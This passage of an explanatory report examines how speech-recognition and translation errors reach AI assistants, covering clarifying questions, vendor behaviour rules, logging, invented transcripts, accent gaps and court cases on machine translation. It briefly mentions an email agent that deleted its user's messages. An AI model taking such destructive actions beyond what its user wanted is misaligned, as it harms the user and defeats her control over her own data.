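Repeating a word doesn't help if it is unfamiliar to the recogniser. A caller can say the name of an unusual drug clearly three times and get three wrong transcripts. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, therefore try to find the cause of an error before asking about it. Their system looks for words that the sound was too poor to identify, words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser, and words missing from the transcript. A language model, GPT-5.2, then asks a question suited to the cause. If the sound was poor, it may ask the user to repeat something or move to a quieter room. If a word was unfamiliar, it may ask the user to spell or explain it. The system checks each reply in the same way and can ask questions for up to three rounds.

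The benefit of the later rounds depended on the type of speech, as these word error rates show:

| Speech | Before asking | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

For speech recorded in noise, each round of questions reduced errors, and the three rounds together removed 31% of them. For accented speech, almost all the improvement came from the first round, so a second question would rarely be worth asking. For clearly read newspaper text, three rounds did no better than having GPT-5.2 correct the transcript from the recogniser's alternative guesses without asking any questions.

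The better transcripts also led to better answers. On two sets of spoken requests, the answers averaged 87 and 84 out of 100 with the correct text, 75 and 69 with distorted sound, and about 83 on both sets after clarification.

These users were also simulated, with GPT-5.2 writing their replies and a clean synthetic voice reading them. To test how much the clean voice helped, Peng and colleagues had it imitate the original speaker's accent. The final error rate on accented speech rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, so about a third of the gain had come from the easier voice. Making the simulated users vague or impatient did not clearly change the quality of the answers.

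Parashar and colleagues compared PARDON with the detectors from this system and found that PARDON removed the same share of errors with fewer interruptions. But they left out the detector for unfamiliar words, because their test covered only errors that repetition could fix. The comparison therefore supports using PARDON in noisy rooms but provides little evidence about drug names or accents, where asking someone to spell a word is likely to work better.

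### OpenAI's rules for voice agents

Developers can also instruct a voice agent to ask when it can't hear the user clearly. For gpt-realtime-2, a model that takes in audio directly, OpenAI advises telling the model not to guess from unclear audio. If a caller says "Check order three one" and the sound cuts off, the agent should not look up order 31. It should explain that it caught only part of the number and ask for it digit by digit. OpenAI also tells developers not to let the model reason about what unclear words might have been.

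The agent should read order numbers, phone numbers and similar details back one digit at a time before using them, because the caller can miss an error when a number is read as a whole. If the caller corrects one digit, the agent should repeat the entire number. A recogniser that gets each digit right 99% of the time gets a ten-digit phone number right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), if the errors are independent. At that error rate, reading the number back is worthwhile whenever a wrong number would cause more than about ten times as much trouble as the check.

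The advice on confirming actions follows the cost rule closely, although OpenAI doesn't put it as a formula:

| Action | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Harmless lookup | Go ahead if the request is clear |
| Lookup that needs an exact number or code | Confirm the number or code first |
| Message to someone | Show or summarise it before sending |
| Change to an account | Confirm first |
| Purchase, cancellation or payment | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence |
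| Action that can't be undone | Confirm explicitly, and offer to pass the case on where appropriate |

OpenAI also warns against confirming too much. An instruction such as "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" can make the agent ask permission to check an order's status. For developers with this problem, the guide's section on an older model, gpt-realtime-1.5, has a sample instruction telling the agent not to ask for any confirmation and to "Be proactive". That may be fine for an agent that only looks things up, but in one that can also delete things, it would remove the protection that the rest of the guide recommends. Summer Yue had removed similar wording from her email agent's files before it started deleting her messages.

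### The general rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, treats a misunderstood task as one of three main kinds of risk. For example, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should normally set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

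The words "as appropriate" leave the model to decide how much uncertainty justifies a question. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants the model to balance finishing the task quickly against favouring reversible steps, keeping its actions in proportion to the goal and avoiding bad surprises. These considerations are roughly the terms of the cost rule, but they have no numerical values.

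OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the August 2026 version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This could help with conversion errors, because a wrong word can put a false premise into a sensible question, as when a recogniser turned "Qing dynasty" into "first dynasty".

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. It discusses how Claude should help each and offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. OpenAI instead ranks instructions by their source, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's.

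The model receives the output of a speech recogniser or translator in place of the user's own words. In OpenAI's scheme, a user's message has authority, but a tool's output normally doesn't. A transcript usually arrives as the user's message, so "Delete the drafts from May" gets the user's full authority even though a program chose the word "Delete". OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's software can't tell how the messages it receives relate to what the user did. A developer could make this clearer by labelling the text as a transcript or translation, though the label wouldn't show which words are wrong.

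### When nothing looks unclear

OpenAI's rule about unclear audio can't work in a cascade, because a text model receives no audio. If the recogniser transcribes the cut-off order number as "Check order 31", the request looks complete. The rule about suspected mistakes has the same weakness, because the model can't suspect an error that leaves no sign in the text. Both rules depend on the model being uncertain, and it is least uncertain when the wrong text is fluent.

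Rules that depend on the action work much better. An agent that always reads back order numbers would say "three, one", and the caller could add the missing digits. An agent that always confirms deletions would ask "Do you want me to delete your drafts from May?" even if it was sure of the request, and the woman who said "Don't" would stop it. The confirmation needs to state the action, because a bare "Shall I go ahead?" would get a "yes" from someone who thinks she has just asked the assistant to keep her drafts.

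Direct-audio models need these rules too. Ray and Barres found that these models often get names and codes wrong, even when callers spell them out.

Confirming only risky actions leaves ordinary questions unchecked. OpenAI treats a lookup as low risk because it changes no data, but a patient who asks about an antifungal and gets an answer about an opioid could still come to harm. Confirming every question would be tiresome, so the agent can instead state what it understood as part of the answer, for example by starting with "Oxycontin is an opioid painkiller, and". This takes about a second and gives the user a chance to object.

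### What the recogniser or translator could pass on

A text model could ask the user better questions if the conversion step passed on more than the finished text. The simplest addition is a confidence score for each word. These scores can help when the audio is noisy, but they are much less useful when the audio is clear and the recogniser gives a wrong word a high score. Peng and colleagues compared a score of this kind with their own error detector, setting both to raise the same number of false alarms. On clear recordings of financial calls, the score found 24% of the wrong words and the detector found 58%. On accented English, the figures were 13% and 39%.

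A confidence score also can't flag a missing word. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "Don't delete the drafts from May", every remaining word may still have a high score. Peng and colleagues trained a separate detector to find speech missing from the transcript. It found 63% of the missing words when parts of the recording had dropped out, but only 22% in ordinary background noise.

Language models seem able to use information about where an error is. In Peng and colleagues' system, GPT-5.2 received the position and likely cause of each suspected error, and its questions led to much better transcripts. When the given cause was wrong, the transcripts still improved about 60% as much as when it was right, which suggests that the position matters more than the cause. This fits the Korean test, where a general warning that the transcript might contain errors didn't help.

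The recogniser could also pass its alternative guesses to the model, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Five guesses at each sentence helped GPT-5.1 a great deal with West Frisian. Parashar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash five guesses at speech from a distant microphone, and it removed only 6% of the errors on AMI and 5% on CHiME-6. Choosing the best guess every time would have removed 28% and 27%. Interrupting the speaker about twice a minute removed more errors than Gemini did.

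Peng and colleagues also found that asking the user worked much better than using the speech recognizer's alternative guesses for noisy or accented speech. When the sound is poor, the right words may not be in any of the guesses.

A recogniser's alternative transcriptions may be more useful for deciding when to ask. Suppose it gives "Delete the drafts from May" a probability of 90%, "Don't delete the drafts from May" 8% and "Delete drafts from May" 2%. The first and third lead to the same action, but the second leads to the opposite one. If doing the wrong thing is 100 times as bad as asking a question, an 8% chance of it easily justifies asking. An assistant could work out the action for each alternative and ask only when the actions differ. This would avoid many pointless questions, although it depends on the right wording being among the alternatives and on the probabilities being realistic.

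Giving the model the original input avoids both problems. In the test by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, the model damaged far fewer correct transcripts when it also had the audio. For translated requests, the original is a line or two of text, so there is little reason to leave it out if the model can read the language at all.

### Translating the request back

A user who doesn't read English can't check an English translation of her request, but the service can translate it back into her language (back-translation) and ask whether it is right. The Kenyan farmer who asked when to plant her beans would hear her question again in Swahili before getting an answer. If "beans" had become another crop, she would probably notice.

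The check fails when the second translation reverses the first mistake, as when *asha*, the health worker's job title, is mistranslated as "hope" and then turns back into *asha*. A Spanish speaker who asks for the nearest *banco*, meaning a bank, could see *banco* again even though the service had searched for benches. This check is weakest for ambiguous words, which are among the most likely to cause a wrong translation.

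Back-translation also can't reveal context lost in a correct translation. The Telugu question about "our country's first satellite" would come back as the same question. The user would approve it, and the model would still lack the clue that she was in India.

Back-translation also raises false alarms, because a correct English translation can come back in clumsy wording. Suppose 5 of 100 requests have a translation error, and back-translation reveals 3 of them but also makes 10 of the 95 correct translations look wrong. The service would then question 13 users to catch 3 errors, and would miss the other 2. That may be worthwhile for a question about a medicine but not for one about the weather. Asking every user to approve the back-translation would be a greater burden, since all 100 would have to answer.

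A better check is to describe the meaning in different words. For *banco*, the service could ask in Spanish whether the user wants somewhere to sit or somewhere to withdraw money. For the health worker, it could ask whether her question is about the duties of a community health worker. The model needs the original text to write such a question, because it can't otherwise detect that the original word has two meanings.

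## Transcripts as a record of what was said

When a voice service does the wrong thing, the developer usually checks the conversation log first. In a cascade, the transcript in the log is the text the model acted on, even if it isn't what the user said. With a direct-audio model, the transcript may be neither what the user said nor what the model acted on.

### Logs of direct-audio models

According to *Realtime*, an OpenAI reference page for developers, the company's voice models take in audio directly and a separate speech recogniser writes the transcript. The recogniser runs independently of the model, so the transcript can arrive before or after the reply. It can also differ from the model's interpretation, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". Transcription is off by default, so a log may contain no version of the user's words.

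In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on a Google forum, a developer reports saying "My wifi doesn't work" to a voice agent built on Gemini. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the agent answered correctly about the wifi. This is one user's report, though others in the thread describe similar trouble with later versions, including Gemini Live 3.8.

Anyone who read only that transcript would think the agent had ignored a customer's sick wife. The reverse error could mislead an investigator even more. If the separate recogniser correctly transcribes a request that the voice model misheard, the log shows a clear request followed by the wrong action, and the model appears to have disobeyed the user.

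The microphone recording may not match what the model received either. OpenAI's optional noise reduction filters the sound before it reaches the model, and a voice detector marks where speech starts and stops. Developers can retrieve the audio as it was after both steps, which is the closest equivalent of the received text for a model that takes audio directly.

### Asking the model for its own transcript

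OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes a way to reduce these mismatches. Each time the user finishes speaking, the developer's software sends the voice model a second request, asking it to transcribe the same audio word for word. The transcript is not added to the conversation. In OpenAI's example, the separate recogniser produced "I had otoo accident", while the voice model interpreted this as "auto accident". In OpenAI's tests, this method cost 3–5 times as much as the separate recogniser when it used only the user's latest words, and 16–22 times as much when it used the whole conversation.

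The second transcript still doesn't show how the model understood the user the first time, because the model processes the audio again under different instructions. First it has to help a caller, then it has to copy the words exactly without guessing. The two runs can interpret an ambiguous sound as different words. Even a perfect transcript wouldn't prove that the first run got the request right. The direct-audio model that answered a request for rap music with the genre "rock" might well have written "rap" if asked for a transcript.

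The model's reply is better evidence of what it understood, because it comes from the first run. In OpenAI's sample session, the voice model's transcript has a caller spelling out his name letter by letter, while the separate recogniser's has only "Minhajul Hoque", so the two disagree about whether he spelled it. But the agent had replied that it heard "Minhajul Hoque" and asked whether that was correct. Reading details back to the caller therefore also improves the log. The details that a model passes to a software tool also show what it understood.

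### Sentences nobody said

Recognisers sometimes add whole sentences that nobody said. In a cascade, the model receives these as part of the user's request.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper invented text in 2023. The researchers used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and transcribed them once in April and again in May. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand.

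"Careless Whisper" confirmed invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because comparing two runs misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right in both runs, then added a different recipe each time.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes (19%), some had made-up names, relationships or illnesses (13%), and some imitated a video presenter or added a website link (8%). In one, a story about a boy and an umbrella gained a "terror knife" and several killings. The harmful group also includes "Thank you for watching!", so the cases vary widely in seriousness.

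Whisper added text that nobody had spoken to 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that this happens because Whisper relies on language modelling and because long pauses in speech leave stretches of background noise, which it fills with words. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for other speakers.

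The pauses probably explain only part of the difference. In the researchers' statistical model, 26 percentage points more silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28% (e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28), but the rate of invented text was about 40% higher for people with aphasia.

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance explains some of the drop but not most of it, because a segment with invented text in one of the first two runs also had it in the other about 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update to Whisper that November.

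### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests show that the problem remains when a recogniser receives no speech at all. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 clips without speech. It produced words for 62% of the silent clips, 97% of the music clips and 90% of the clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. Such rates depend heavily on which sounds are used and what counts as text. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's figure for silence rises to 100%.

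These rates are much higher than the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper* because the clips in that study contained speech. Many services also use a voice detector to keep silence from reaching the recogniser. But Whisper is still widely used, and Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month.

Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI now invent text too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of recordings that contained only noise, and a FunASR model did so for 29%. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, after finding no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 segments through services from five other companies. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the other services.

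Direct-audio models can invent speech too. *HalluAudio* (2026) includes an example that pairs a recording containing no intelligible speech with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie," and GPT-4o-Audio-Preview gave a sentence about rising tuition costs. The question assumes there is a speaker, which may have encouraged these answers, but Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly answered that there was white noise.

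Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that an OpenAI recogniser from December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations (words nobody said) than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. Salama doesn't give the number of hallucinations, so it isn't clear how many remain.

OpenAI's next recogniser, GPT-Transcribe, accepts a list of words the developer expects, such as names of medicines. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to check that listed words don't appear in the transcript when nobody said them. In a clinic, a wrongly added medicine would be especially hard to notice, because it would be one that doctors there often prescribe.

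Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it leave out real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included audio without speech. It wrote words for 17% of the silent clips but recovered 41% of the spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. A builder should therefore measure both kinds of error, since a recogniser that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on silence.

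### Whose words come out wrong

The same team returned to AphasiaBank in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), using transcripts that six commercial services had produced in October 2023. Every service had a word error rate 6–10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for people without it. The average was 21% for people whose aphasia makes it hard to produce words, 13% for those with more fluent aphasia and 7% for people without aphasia. The researchers confirmed 56 cases of invented text, all by Whisper, and 53 of them were in recordings of people with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of the segments.

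Mei and colleagues also asked six people with aphasia how a recogniser should transcribe a sentence that began "H- h- he he wanted to" and included a false start. All six chose the tidiest version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and strongly agreed that it best reflected what a speaker would have meant. But a doctor following a patient's recovery may need every repeat. A tidy transcript can be better input for an assistant, but it leaves out some of what was said, so it makes sense to keep a verbatim transcript too.

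Accents make a large difference too, and newer recognisers don't reliably reduce it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it clearly shrank over time in only two sets. Gaps for most other accents would be smaller, because the comparison used the worst one in each set.

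Some newer systems did much worse than older ones. On short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper. A builder who switches to a newer recogniser can therefore make the service much worse for some users without seeing any problem in tests on American speech.

Direct-audio models are also less accurate with some accents. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of spoken questions in General American voices and 88.1% in Mandarin-accented ones.

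In a dispute over what someone said, a transcript is weaker evidence against a person with aphasia or an unfamiliar accent. These speakers have the most to gain from a recording that can prove the transcript wrong.

### When the recording is gone

The Associated Press reported that Nabla's tool for transcribing and summarising doctors' appointments kept no recordings (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*). It used a version of Whisper, which OpenAI had warned against using in "high-risk domains". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool, and it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits.

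Nabla erased the audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla said it was working to reduce invented text and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. That check relies on the clinician's memory of the visit. A clinician would probably notice "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medicine that Whisper invented in one of the AphasiaBank recordings, but might miss a wrong dose of a real medicine.

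Nabla's practice may have changed since then, and the recognisers certainly have. OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper, whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. Better recognisers make fewer errors, but a clinic still can't check the remaining ones without the audio.

### Tracing an error

To trace an error, an investigator needs the original input, the received text, the version and settings of each program, and the action taken. Suppose an assistant in a cascade has deleted a woman's drafts from May, and she insists that she told it not to. If the developer kept the sound both before and after filtering, the records can show where the "don't" disappeared:

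| Microphone recording | Filtered audio | Received text | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete" | "Don't delete" | "Delete" | Speech recogniser |
| "Don't delete" | "Delete" | "Delete" | Noise filter or voice detector |
| "Don't delete" | "Don't delete" | "Don't delete" | Assistant |
| "Delete" | "Delete" | "Delete" | The woman's own words, or the microphone |

The first, second and fourth cases look identical from the received text alone. A translated request needs the same treatment, with the user's own wording as the original. If an agent has compacted its history, the record should include every summary. In Summer Yue's case, the summaries could show whether compaction dropped her instruction.

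The record should include settings and versions because both can change the text. The settings include the language, the strength of the noise filter and any list of expected words. Even with the version recorded, an investigator may not be able to repeat an error. Whisper invented different text for the same recording even on its least random setting. Providers also withdraw hosted models. The recogniser that OpenAI released in December 2025 will shut down about 14 months after its release, on the same day as whisper-1. The developer therefore has to save the text when the system produces it.

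### The cost of keeping recordings

A recording reveals more than a transcript. It can identify the speaker, convey their emotional state and include other people in the room, such as the relatives who help farmers use an advice service. Burke and Schellmann report that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let a health network give technology companies audio of her child's appointment. Deleting the audio protects patients from leaks and from uses they never agreed to.

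Services can keep some of the evidence with less intrusion on privacy. OpenAI lets developers save the probabilities that its recogniser assigned to the words in a transcript. Developers can use these to find doubtful words after the audio is gone, although they will miss many errors. A service could also keep recordings only from people who agree to it, as AphasiaBank does. Those recordings are enough to measure how often the recogniser fails, but they don't help a patient outside the sample who disputes a note.

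For individual complaints, the service has to keep the recording at least until someone is likely to notice the error. A person who asked for one song and got another will know within seconds, so there is little reason to keep that audio. Someone may take days to notice that an email was deleted. A wrong medicine in a patient's notes might go unnoticed until the next appointment, months later. The recordings that need to be kept longest are therefore often among the most private. For these, the clinic could let the patient choose whether to have the audio kept, store it encrypted for a fixed period and open it only if someone questions the note.

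## Machine translation before courts, police and hospitals

Good records can show where a message changed, but someone still has to be responsible for the result. Courts, police forces and hospitals have already had to decide who. Most of their cases concern translation between a person and an institution, so they apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

### The ChatGPT letter in AA v SOSHD

On 5 October 2026 a British immigration tribunal issued its decision on AA's appeal against the refusal of his protection claim. One of his witnesses, YR, had written in a letter that the two men had been politically active together in Egypt and that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes the judge's account of the hearing.

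YR first told the judge that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed an odd sentence at the end, a chatbot's offer of further help left in by mistake. It began "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format" and went on to offer more neutral wording. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

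The fault was an added sentence, like the comments that Gemma 4 attached to its translations of Swiss court rulings, and it was easy to spot once someone read to the end. The passages that Lee quotes show no sign of a mistranslation, but a change to YR's own claims would have been much harder to notice. For example, the English letter called AA one of the "distinguished members" of the party. If the Arabic had called him only a member, nobody could have known without comparing the two texts. There is no evidence that this happened, but the added sentence was still there after the daughter compared the texts, so her check may not have been very thorough.

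The Home Secretary's representative objected that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had been used to translate it, since a person had also taken part in the translation. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how far machine translation weakens evidence, and a decision at this level would not bind other judges.

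The judge did expect more of AA's solicitors. He called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who had filed the letter, had to notice the sentence. He also found it unfortunate that a witness due to give oral evidence had not produced a statement with a Statement of Truth, a signed declaration that the contents are true.

Lawyers in these tribunals must already make sure that their legal arguments are factually and legally accurate. The Upper Tribunal said so in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a decision about false citations ("UK" stands for the appellant's name). That duty concerns arguments, but the criticism in AA's case suggests that judges expect similar care with translated letters.

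However, solicitors can't just paste a client's Arabic letter into ChatGPT to check it. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools* reports that, according to the same decision, doing this with a confidential document gives up confidentiality and legal privilege. It is safer to have a qualified translator check the letter. A good translation matters a great deal in asylum cases because they often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant. In another appeal, the Upper Tribunal ordered a new hearing so that the First-tier Tribunal could assess the appellant's credibility against a certified translation.

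### "Can I find the car?"

In June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled on a machine translation in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*. A Kansas trooper, Ryan Wolting, had stopped Cruz-Zamora in September 2017 for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the translations off the screen.

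Wolting testified that he typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Google Translate rendered the first version as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

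The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court found that it had failed to do so. The patrol car's camera recorded the answers, but nobody had kept the typed questions or their translations, so the court couldn't tell what Cruz-Zamora had said yes to. An interpreter counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora told Wolting that he didn't understand.

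According to the transcript, just before Cruz-Zamora said yes, he said in Spanish that something was "in front of the car because I'm going to look for it". He may have been trying to make sense of a question about looking for something, though the court didn't discuss the remark.

The government also argued that the court should admit the evidence because Wolting had relied on Google Translate in good faith. American courts sometimes admit evidence on this ground when an officer reasonably relies on someone else's mistake. The government added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether any translation is right, even one from a live interpreter.

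The court rejected the argument because it was unreasonable for Wolting to use Google Translate to get consent for a search that would otherwise be illegal. It accepted that an officer might reasonably use the tool to ask for a name or a destination. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The error harmed first the driver and then the prosecution, because the court excluded the drugs from evidence.

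A year earlier, a Texas court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Salas Antuna*. The officer in that case used almost the same wording, including *buscar*, but he first asked in English and pointed, and the driver responded by opening the trunk. The driver's action was evidence of what he had understood, separate from the wording. The Kansas judge noted that Cruz-Zamora had done nothing comparable to show that he understood.

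Two later cases from Pennsylvania had different outcomes. In the first, a trooper and a driver named Carmenates passed a phone back and forth, and one of the driver's answers came out as a sentence about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them. In 2021 an appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence, according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog.

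In the second case, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the court again found no valid consent. But *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* reports that the court still upheld the search under the automobile exception, which lets police search a vehicle without a warrant if they have good reason to expect evidence inside.

Google Translate has improved since 2017, and a current system told that it was translating for a traffic stop would probably choose *registrar*, the usual verb for searching a car. But the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed, unlike the sentence about the bear, which everyone could see was wrong. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports that experts share this worry.

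### A greeting and an arrest

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted on Facebook a photo of himself next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo made the mistranslation look plausible to the Israeli police. They arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to rpstranslations, which cites news reports from the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest. The police released him once they discovered the mistake, and Facebook apologised.

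Unlike Cruz-Zamora, this man wasn't in a conversation where he could show confusion. He didn't ask for a translation and may not have known that one existed. But the original was still on the page, and an officer who read Arabic could have prevented the arrest in a few seconds.

### The American rule for health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care, and a 2024 regulation under it has a specific rule on machine translation. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, to those that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs, and to bodies set up under Title I of the Act, such as insurance marketplaces. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

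- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Meeting one of the three conditions is enough. A discharge letter with a drug dose would meet at least the second, while a notice about parking probably meets none. The translator must also be qualified. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) explains that this means proven ability in both languages, accuracy, impartiality and respect for confidentiality. A relative such as YR's daughter would be unlikely to qualify, however good her English is.

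The same letter defines machine translation as automated, instant and "text based". Under a separate paragraph, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter whenever a conversation requires interpretation, so a speech-translation app alone would not meet this duty.

The letter, which isn't itself binding, allows for emergencies. If a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, machine translation may be reasonable while the service finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. Where the rule requires no review, the patient should get a warning that the translation may contain errors, although a patient who can't read the original can't find them.

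The 2024 regulation's requirement for human review was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, although other parts of the regulation are no longer in force. A federal court struck those parts down in October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) also describes them as the provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. They don't concern translation.

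The rule could affect AI assistants directly. Suppose a hospital's website translates a patient's Spanish question about a dose into English so that a model can answer it. Accuracy is essential for such a question, so on a literal reading of the rule, a qualified translator would have to review the English first, and the patient would no longer get an instant answer. If the model read and answered the Spanish itself, the rule might not apply, because there would be no separate translation, but the model could still misunderstand the question.

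### Canada's GCtranslate

Canada's federal government has built GCtranslate, a tool for translating between English and French. The government's Translation Bureau trained it on its own bilingual texts. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) reports that the roll-out began on 30 April 2026 and that staff had already translated more than 300 million words with the tool.

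In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. A large number is almost inevitable at this scale, since even one serious error per 100,000 words would add up to 3,000 in 300 million words. To judge the tool, readers would need to know the error rate, how serious the errors were and how many got past a reviewer.

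Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* shows an error in which "Bin" is translated as "Poubelle". That means a rubbish bin and would be wrong for a storage bin, for example. As with *banco*, the word has more than one sense and a label gives the translator no context. The presentation recommends AI translation for informal emails, notes and minutes of internal meetings.

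The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal work. It requires institutions to have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers, and strongly recommends a review of all others. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells employees that they remain responsible for complying with the Official Languages Act.

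That division of duties depends on having enough translators. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave. Not all of them are translators, and the government says it will adjust the plan if demand rises. But Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, says a qualified professional must be involved to avoid errors. If reviewers become scarce, departments may treat more texts as routine.

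The employees' union points out that more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so poor quality mostly affects French speakers. An English-speaking employee who publishes a bad French text may never notice the problem.

### When there is no interpreter

The alternative to machine translation is often no translation. Colliander reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month in nearly 250 languages, and professional translators could never cover more than a small part of that. Even in the Kansas case, Wolting used Google Translate to learn where the driver was from, where he was going and who owned the car. The farming services in Kenya and Bihar also give advice to people who couldn't get it from an English-only system.

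Hospitals can also benefit from machine translation. In the *Irish Times* column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) presents AI translation in an emergency department as good news and argues that a tool that works there can work in most places. That conclusion seems too broad, because emergency staff can examine the patient, watch for confusion and ask again, while someone reading a translated letter can do none of these. Still, a paramedic who needs to know where a patient hurts is better off with an imperfect translation than with none.

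### Who should answer for the error

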